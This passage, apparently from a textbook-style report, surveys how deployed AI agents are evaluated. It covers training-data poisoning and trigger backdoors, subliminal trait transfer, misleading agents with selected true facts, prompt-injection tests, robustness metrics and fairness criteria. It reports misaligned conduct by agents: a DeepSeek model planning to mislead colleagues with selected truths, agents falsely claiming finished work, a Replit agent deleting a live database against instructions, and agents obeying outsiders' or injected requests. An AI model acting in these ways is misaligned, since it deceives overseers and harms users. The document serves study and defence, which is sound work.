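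The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. The researchers counted it as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50.

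The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With 250 documents it succeeded at every model size, with rises above 200, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model. The tests in the previous section would therefore probably miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

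Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. Suppose the largest training set, of 260 billion tokens, is made up of 1,000-token documents. Reviewers who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A program that scans every document would do better here, because random tokens look nothing like prose, but an attacker with another aim could write fluent text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes planted data that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

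The threshold of 250 examples is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool in one specific situation might take more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

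### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A poisoned document contains the behaviour the attacker wants to teach, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download.

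The experimenter instructs a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, leaving out the instruction about the animal. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. Both students then answer neutral questions about their favourite animal.

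Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect and found it stronger for politicians than for animals. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the control student mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump did so in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

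The results varied widely. Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. Traits transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Filtering fails because the signal does not depend on the subject of the data. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's (as explained in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that models cannot name the trait even when shown hundreds or thousands of the examples, and that the model's internal activity on the data gave no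 sign of it.

Number lists are unusual training data, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits can also pass through code and written reasoning, which developers do train models on. Testing the student only for the teacher's trait may not be enough. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could make its student prefer a related one.

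Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the danger is narrower than this suggests. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

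This is good evidence that the effect is fragile, but it is less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes its own agent. Such a company may well choose LoRA to save money and train with the same system prompt it will use in deployment, and Nief and colleagues found the effect under those conditions. They also could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its procedure.

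### Auditing a model after training

If the data gives no sign of a trait, the change in the model's parameters still might. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They reason that a trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time, while useful skills should vary, because a coding dataset and a dialogue dataset call for different ones. For any direction v in the space of parameters, they define its inconsistency as

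ρ(v) = variance of the changes along v / (average change along v)².

A direction with low ρ is a candidate for the trait. The estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree. If the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any skill's, then at most about (1/10)², or 1%, of the estimate's squared length points away from the trait, apart from a small error term. An auditor can then exaggerate the direction and see what the model starts to talk about.

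The guarantee holds only if the trait appears consistently, the tasks do not depend on it, and the datasets differ enough. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The traits in the experiments were preferences for animals, which are much easier to recognise in a model's answers than, say, a slight tendency to oversell.

Auditors can also try to infer whether a document was in the training data, usually from how the model responds to it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from separate passages to judge whole documents and collections. For models that handle both images and text, *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) reports detecting between 13.5% and 66.8% of the training items, depending on the model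 and data, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Fine-tuning data was easier to detect than pretraining data. At these rates, if one in ten of the tested items was in the training data, only 23% to 60% of the flagged items would have been in it.

*idSCD* (2026), which identifies whole datasets, warns that its results are statistical evidence, not proof. Both this method and parameter gradients require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model through an online service could not run either, but it could ask the developer to do so.

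### Documents, memory and tools

Data that the agent reads after training is easier to check, but the checks have to run repeatedly. For a retrieved document, a program can confirm that it comes from an approved source and is the current version, and can flag a price that differs from the billing system. (Instructions planted in such text are a matter for robustness testing.)

An agent's memory needs more care, because the agent may treat its own old mistake as a fact. Suppose it notes that a customer has confirmed her identity when she has only given her name. Every later run that reads the note may skip the identity check. The deployer can store each note with an expiry date, the run it came from, and the tool result that supports it, and can require the agent to recheck facts that can change.

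The deployer can keep a digital fingerprint of each approved tool description and stop the agent if the text changes. This doesn't catch a description that was wrong when approved, so a tester also needs to call the tool with known inputs and compare the results with the description. Checks on tool results need to cover their age as well as their format. In Mirto and colleagues' hypothetical medical case, the laboratory record was correctly formatted but 105 minutes old.

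A check that reads only the agent's log can't establish whether the log matches the facts. A rule about restoring lines can refer to the recorded end of a contract or to its actual end, and Huang shows that the two agree only if the records are available and up to date. If two runs leave identical logs but the contract has actually ended in only one of them, the checker must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. More rules won't fix this, so someone has to consult another source, such as the signed contract.

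### When every item is true

A selection of true facts could still mislead the agent even if all of these checks pass. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such an attack from real Twitter posts about six news events. One language model, the Writer, selects true fragments and drafts a story that favours a chosen rumour without stating it. Another, the Editor, cuts the story into short posts and orders them to suggest connections. A third, the Director, rejects anything untrue and sends weak drafts back for revision. The agent under attack sees only the finished posts.

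In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had claimed. Across 14 models, commercial models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time on average, and downloadable ones 70.6%. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model with one prompt.

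These rates need some caution. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so accepting one was unjustified but not always factually wrong. The models are also old. The newest, Claude 4.5 Haiku, accepted 42.4%, against 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may resist better. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports a separate test of six small models. In that test, belief in the rumour distinguished misleading feeds from ordinary reporting only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing), so some of the acceptance may reflect a general readiness to agree.

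Adding a judge model helped little. In the follow-up, the judge saw the original posts and five agents' reports but still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. All five agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

The follow-up also tests a defence called Grounded Monitor. A language model labels each post as either establishing the claim, if the post is accurate, or only making it plausible. The monitor raises an alarm when the posts push strongly towards a claim but none would establish it. It flagged 144 of 158 misleading feeds (91.1%) and 7 of 158 ordinary feeds about the same events (4.4%). At these rates, if one feed in a hundred were misleading, only about 17% of the alarms would be correct.

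The monitor did much worse on feeds that Hu and colleagues built around true claims using the same procedure. It found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of these feeds, so it could raise a false alarm on up to 61.2% of them. One reason is that it examines posts one at a time, so it misses conclusions that several posts establish together.

The researchers also gave agents the monitor's warnings and a new option to answer "uncertain", which raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from greater reluctance to accept any claim, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours and an agent that accepted none of them would have scored 66.4%. The four models were most accurate when fictional names replaced the real ones, scoring between 68.3% and 76.8%.

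An agent can mislead through selective reporting even without an outside attacker. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, records a DeepSeek model planning how to explain a choice to colleagues without giving its real reason. Its reasoning includes the line "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." An agent that relies on another agent's summary could receive accurate statements that omit the fact that matters.

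### Correct data, wrong decision

Complete and correct data does not guarantee a sensible decision either. In the recorded telecom run that ended in a needless top-up, only running out of data could have justified the sale. Two usage readings showed that the customer had data left, and the agent had told the customer so. Huang proposes to catch such cases by recording which facts each action rests on and checking that those facts still hold when the agent acts. This method checks the decision, and it depends on a program correctly extracting the agent's reasons from the text.

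It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent had bad data or used its data badly, as Anthropic's developers found with the research agent that Ge and colleagues describe. A company that keeps the exact documents and tool results from each run can at least find out which problem it has to fix.

### Constructed example: the telecom agent's data

Before release, the phone company checks its account records and finds that every contract end date is a valid date. Staff then compare 500 randomly chosen records with the signed contracts and find 6 wrong dates, or 1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.4%. In 2 of the 6, the record shows a contract as still running when it has ended. If the agent restored one of those lines, the rule check would not detect the error.

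The notes field accepts any text, so an instruction planted there would pass the format rules. The company cannot inspect the model's training data. It asks the developer about its checks and receives only a summary.

Staff also compare the 300 test tasks with last month's conversations. Of the real customers who asked for a top-up, 35% had more than 1 GB left, while none of the invented ones did, so the company now knows to add tasks with such customers. But these customers' usage records are correct and pass every data check, regardless of what the agent sells them.

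## Robustness testing

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries the task again, when a customer words the request differently, or when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. People use "robustness" to mean resistance to any of these failures, but these are separate properties, and each needs its own evidence.

Consistency means an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Robustness to ordinary variation means it still succeeds when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request, the order of the fields in a record, or a tool that stops responding for a few seconds. Robustness to an attacker means it keeps to its task when somebody chooses the input to make it misbehave.

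### Averages and worst cases

A tester can estimate consistency and robustness to ordinary variation by sampling. Repeated runs sample the agent's own randomness, and the company can see in its logs how customers phrase things and how often tools fail. The quantity of interest is an average,

failure rate = Σ P(x) f(x),

where P(x) is how often input x occurs in use, f(x) is the probability that the agent fails on it, and the sum runs over all inputs. More runs make the estimate more precise.

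Attackers try different inputs and reuse whatever works rather than picking inputs at random, so the relevant quantity is closer to the largest f(x) among all the inputs they can produce. Suppose the telecom agent gives away account details in response to one message in a million. At 10,000 conversations a day, ordinary customers would send such a message about once in 100 days. A test with 300 random messages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

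A successful attack in a test proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks do not rule out success by a more persistent attacker. The bound from clean runs does not cover inputs an attacker chooses.

Someone also has to decide which variations the agent must handle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope lists the intended users, the expected inputs, the assumptions about tools, and any hostile conditions the system should withstand. The telecom agent's envelope might specify whether the agent must handle customers who write in Welsh, or a ten-minute billing system outage. Without an envelope, people can keep arguing about whether a failed test counts.

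### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for agents, grouped under four headings taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The study does not cover attacks.

Their measure of outcome consistency is

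C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, which is p(1 − p) and can't exceed 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if its runs always turn out alike and 0 if they succeed half the time.

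An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row on one task. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Agent | Average success | Eight successes in a row | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1 |
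| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The agents in the top two rows have the same average, but the one that always fails on the same tasks is much easier to manage because its developers can find those tasks and send them to staff. The consistency score shouldn't be read alone, since the agent in the bottom row is perfectly consistent but never succeeds.

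Using only a few runs inflates the agent's score. With K runs of each task, an agent that succeeds with probability p has a measured score of (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K on average. At five runs, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Three further metrics cover how the agent reaches its result. They measure how much the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost vary between runs. An agent might use 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes it hard to budget for. Similar paths help an auditor learn what a normal run looks like, but an agent that can try another route may cope better when something blocks the usual one.

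### Measuring robustness and confidence

To measure fault robustness, the tester runs the same tasks with and without artificial tool failures:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the success rate under normal conditions and Acc_fault is the rate with the faults. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The same ratio serves for rephrased requests and for changed interfaces, such as a date that arrives in a different format. An agent that drops from 20% to 18% also scores 0.9, so this metric too needs the success rate beside it.

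Predictability concerns whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. This matters for an agent that can hand customers to staff, because it needs some reason to do so. After each run the tester asks the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100, and sorts the runs into bins by confidence. Calibration is then

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of runs in bin b, N is the total, c̄_b is the average confidence in the bin and ȳ_b is the share of its runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in 60 runs and succeeds in 45 of them (75%), then reports 60% confidence in another 40 and succeeds in 24 (60%). Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.91.

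Staff need more than good calibration to decide which runs to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to pick out the bad runs. Discrimination measures the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures gets 0.97.

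Under safety, one metric is the share of runs that break no rule (S_comp), and the other is 1 minus the average severity of the runs that do break one (S_harm). Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out. An agent that scores 0.80 on each of those three and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. Because rare disasters barely affect an average, they set a separate, hard constraint against any fall in safety. But 0.99 looks excellent even on its own, which suggests that a company would do better to look directly at the number of severe violations.

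### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

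Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each request in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. They also changed the format of the data and tools, made tool calls fail at random, and used GPT-4o to look for rule violations in the logs.

In models released over a period of just over two years, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models can solve a task in more ways.

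Rewording a request hurt performance more than breaking a tool did. On GAIA, several models did markedly worse with reworded questions. Most of the strongest models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer service agent has few possible actions, so it still picks the right one after slightly misreading a request. Some of the loss may be due to faulty rewording, since the automatic clean-up removed stray formatting and very short texts but would not catch a version that had lost a detail.

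Nearly all models scored high on fault handling, but the test may have been mild. A program disrupted each tool call with a probability of 20%. In the published pseudocode, the program itself then retries a disrupted call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran that way, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. But every model was overconfident on the customer service tasks, and most models' confidence scores identified failures on those tasks no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With most of these models, a company would have gained little by routing customers to staff whenever its agent reported low confidence.

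Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare but did occur.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because two agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never fails wouldn't need this, but no current agent comes close on realistic tasks. Their argument seems right, but their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. It comes from two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and from one basic agent set-up for each. They also set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where they could. This probably makes those agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with the provider's defaults, and comparing their consistency with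 that of other models is not quite fair.

### Trouble in the agent's surroundings

Benchmarks normally give an agent an environment that contains only what the task needs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how agents perform when the environment has hazards. They started from 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as email, payment and shopping apps. For each task they built a plain version, up to four versions with one hazard each, and a compound version with all the hazards that fit the task. The user's request and the correct final state are the same in every version, so a lower pass rate than on the plain version shows the effect of the hazards.

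In one task, the user asks the agent to change a payment app's password to one that the user has chosen. The four hazards look like this:

- Authority: someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. A friend called Michael emails that the chosen password is too short and proposes another. The agent should keep to the user's choice.
- Fault: the app returns an error when the agent changes the password, without revealing whether the change went through. The agent should check before it tries again.
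- Boundary: someone asks for an action in an app that the task does not involve. Another friend wants the agent to text him the new password so that he can pay the rent.
- Injection: text in a record tells whoever reads it to do something outside the task. An email that imitates the payment company asks for the new password in reply.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 69.5% on the plain tasks and 31.3% on the compound versions. To compare the hazards, Lia and Dipta define the cost of each one as the relative fall in pass rate,

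cost = 1 − (pass rate with the hazard / pass rate on the plain versions of the same tasks).

| Hazard | Average cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 42.2% | 39.6% to 44.9% |
| Fault | 21.8% | 19.3% to 24.3% |
| Boundary | 19.3% | 17.5% to 21.1% |
| Injection | 9.7% | 8.0% to 11.4% |

Pass rates on the plain tasks poorly predicted pass rates on the compound versions. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed between 92.4% and 92.5% of the plain tasks, but only 45.8%, 29.5% and 27.5% of the compound versions, respectively. GPT-6 Astra passed slightly fewer plain tasks (90.8%) but came first on the compound versions, passing 72.5%.

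Authority and boundary requests hurt stronger models more than weaker ones, while faults hurt stronger models less. One reason is that stronger models read more of the available material. Gemini 3.8 Flash encountered the authority message in 98% of its compound runs, compared with 50% for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the Qwen model with the fewest active parameters. An agent can pass because it never opened the email containing the request, so a test should record whether the agent encountered the hazard as well as whether it passed. In compound runs where the agent encountered the message, the average model followed authority requests 46.2% of the time, boundary requests 23.9% and injected instructions 19.5%.

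Several hazards often break the same task, so the separate losses add up to 67.3 percentage points, compared with a loss of 38.2 points when all the hazards occur together. Some models did better with all the hazards present than with the authority message alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, passed 56.0% of the compound versions but 45.6% of those with just the authority message. Several odd messages at once may make an agent more cautious, in which case the compound version is not the hardest test.

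Faults did much more damage in Lia and Dipta's study than in the one by Rabanser and colleagues, probably because Lia and Dipta place the error on an action the task requires and leave the agent unsure whether the action took effect. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. On one attempt, the agent checked its past payments, saw that Alex had the money and moved on. On another, it paid Alex again. Both attempts passed all eleven of the benchmark's requirements because the outcome check confirmed who had received $200 payments but didn't count the payments.

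The agents' own reports were little help in finding such errors. In 27.4% of runs on the plain tasks and 61.4% on the compound versions, the agent ended by claiming to have finished a task or taken an action when it had not.

The measured effect of authority requests should be interpreted with some caution. In 195 of the 206 scenarios from which they built the tasks, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages before starting. The password task, for example, includes "I may have emails about this," which an agent could reasonably take as a hint that the emails matter. Under the standing instructions, the agent also had to do only what the user explicitly asked and could never ask anyone for confirmation. A human assistant who read Michael's email would probably check with the user, and Pan and colleagues count stopping to escalate as reliable behaviour. The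 agents could still stop and report that they had not finished, but they did so in only 1.7% of the runs in which they read an authority message. The study therefore shows that agents are bad at noticing who is entitled to change a task, but it probably overstates how often this would cause harm in a deployment where the agent can ask.

Nor is 31.3% a forecast of success in daily use, because Lia and Dipta planted every hazard that fitted into every compound task. If a hazard occurs in a share q of real cases, the expected pass rate is

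(1 − q) × plain rate + q × rate with the hazard.

If authority requests appeared in 1% of cases, the average model's pass rate would fall from 69.5% to about 69.2%. A company can use its own records to estimate how often tool errors occur or relatives interfere, but not how often attacks will happen, because the attacker decides that.

### Testing against an attacker

To test for prompt injection, a tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and specifies the harmful action it should cause. A program then checks whether the agent took that action. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

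The tester also has to check whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that discards every suspicious document is safe from injection but of little use. In one experiment, an agent protected by PromptGuard, a detector that discards any text it flags, completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

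Human attackers can be more inventive than a fixed list of attacks, so some tests are public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one organised by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre among the competition's partners, and lists the harms covered as leaks of private data, destruction of data, takeover of systems and unintended payments.

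A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks got through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and extra attempts keep failing on the hard ones. The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted, since it was 4.7% for these selected attacks but 0.5% for everything the competition's participants tried.

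More recent models are better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's resistance for the model's system card, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
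| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An outside firm made the benchmark, but the comparison comes from a developer whose own models take the top four places, so it would be good if other developers published their results on the same terms. Even at these low rates, an attacker who can make many attempts may succeed. Someone who could plant text in 1,000 customers' records would expect about two successes if the benchmark's 0.2% rate carried over.

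The same model can also resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A telecom company therefore can't use the coding result to estimate the risk for an agent that reads customers' notes.

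The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection attack succeeded against Opus 5 working in a web browser across 129 test scenarios. It adds that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result covers only the attacks and scenarios tested, and defences that passed fixed sets of attacks have failed against attackers who adapt. In research described by Help Net Security, ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average, while adaptive attackers got into up to 10% of 40 known weak spots.

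The number of attacks in a test is a poor guide to its coverage. In the same research, a model retrained on 7,132 successful attacks could still be hijacked in up to 19 of those 40 cases, while a copy retrained on 4,282 attacks from a different tool could be hijacked in at most 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few attacks in different wordings. Forty cases is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. A company told that an agent has withstood thousands of attacks could therefore ask how many different kinds there were.

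An attack test can show that one agent is harder to attack than another at a stated level of effort in a stated setting. This helps in choosing between models, but a company that needs a guarantee has to limit what a hijacked agent can do, for example with a gate on its tool calls.

### What robustness tests miss

Most robustness metrics measure whether an agent's results stay the same under changes in wording, tools or random variation, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time scores well. The success rate should reveal the mistake, but only if the grader counts it as one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user does not want.

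Robustness tests miss variations that nobody thought of. Rabanser and colleagues did not include changes to database structure or new versions of tools, both of which happen regularly in real companies. Lia and Dipta left out requests from other AI agents. They also ran a small trial on AgentDojo, an established test of prompt injection, which shows how much testers can miss by using only the established attack. They gave three models four attempts at each of ten tasks. AgentDojo's own attack, a message that pretends to come from the user, failed in all 120 runs. Polite requests, such as one from a friend to send his refund to his sister's account, succeeded in 82 of 120.

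Rabanser and colleagues review several well-known incidents, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and conclude that their metrics could have identified each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents knowing how each had ended, which is easier than choosing the right test in advance. Before release, a tester at Replit would have needed to think of that instruction and of the situations in which the agent might ignore it.

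A change to the deployment weakens robustness results even more than simple task results, because a new tool adds ways to fail that the testers had not listed.

### Constructed example: the telecom agent under strain

The phone company picks 50 of its test tasks and runs each eight times. The agent succeeds in all eight runs of 40 tasks, in no runs of 4 tasks, and in exactly half the runs of the other 6. Its average success rate is 86% and its outcome consistency is 44/50, or 0.88. The 6 unstable tasks all involve customers with two phone lines, so the developers know where to look for the cause.

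Staff then make the top-up tool charge the account and return an error. In 7 of 20 runs, the agent charges the customer a second time. The company changes the tool to ignore repeated requests. This creates a new deployment, so the company reruns the affected tests.

To test for prompt injection, staff plant 60 different instructions in the notes field of invented accounts, each telling the agent to reveal the account holder's address to the caller. All 60 fail, but an outside tester who can revise each attempt succeeds on the second day. The company can't estimate a daily rate of disclosures from this result, but it now asks whether the agent needs to read the notes.

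After the comparison with real customers, staff also added ten tasks in which a customer with more than 1 GB left asks for a top-up. The agent sells the top-up in all 80 runs, however the customer words the request. The staff who wrote the tasks listed the charge as part of the correct final state because the customer had asked for it, so the agent scores 100% for success and 1 for consistency.

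## Fairness testing

While robustness tests vary details of the task, fairness tests look at details of the person, such as sex, race or age. A tester may check whether such a detail changes what the agent does, or whether the agent's mistakes affect one group more than another. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers developed the main criteria for programs that make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several that compare groups. Three of them, restated for hiring, are:

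- Equal selection rates: the program selects the same share of applicants from each group.
- Equal error rates: it rejects the same share of qualified applicants in each group, and selects the same share of unqualified ones.
- Equal predictive value: of the applicants it selects, the same share is qualified in each group.

A tester needs only the decisions and each person's group to compare selection rates. The other two criteria also require knowing who was actually qualified, which employers rarely learn about people they rejected.

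Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a criterion for individuals. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where X is what the program knows about the person, A is the person's actual group, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision the program would have made had the group been a′. The equation has to hold for every decision y and every other group a′.

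It is hard to say what else in a person's life would have been different if their gender had been different. A woman with a gap in her career might have had no gap as a man, or might have studied something else. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), a critique of this approach, argues more generally that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

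Testers usually avoid the problem by using counterfactual pairs, which are two test cases identical except for one feature, such as the applicant's name. If the decision differs within pairs more often than between repeated runs of the same case, the name affects the decision. This test is narrower than the one Kusner and colleagues define, because everything else about the applicant stays fixed.

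### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50% are qualified, and in group B, 20% are. An agent selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
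| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, but the other two group criteria are not met. Group B's selection rate is 53% of group A's. Under the four-fifths rule, a screen for discrimination in US employment law, any ratio below 80% is a warning sign.

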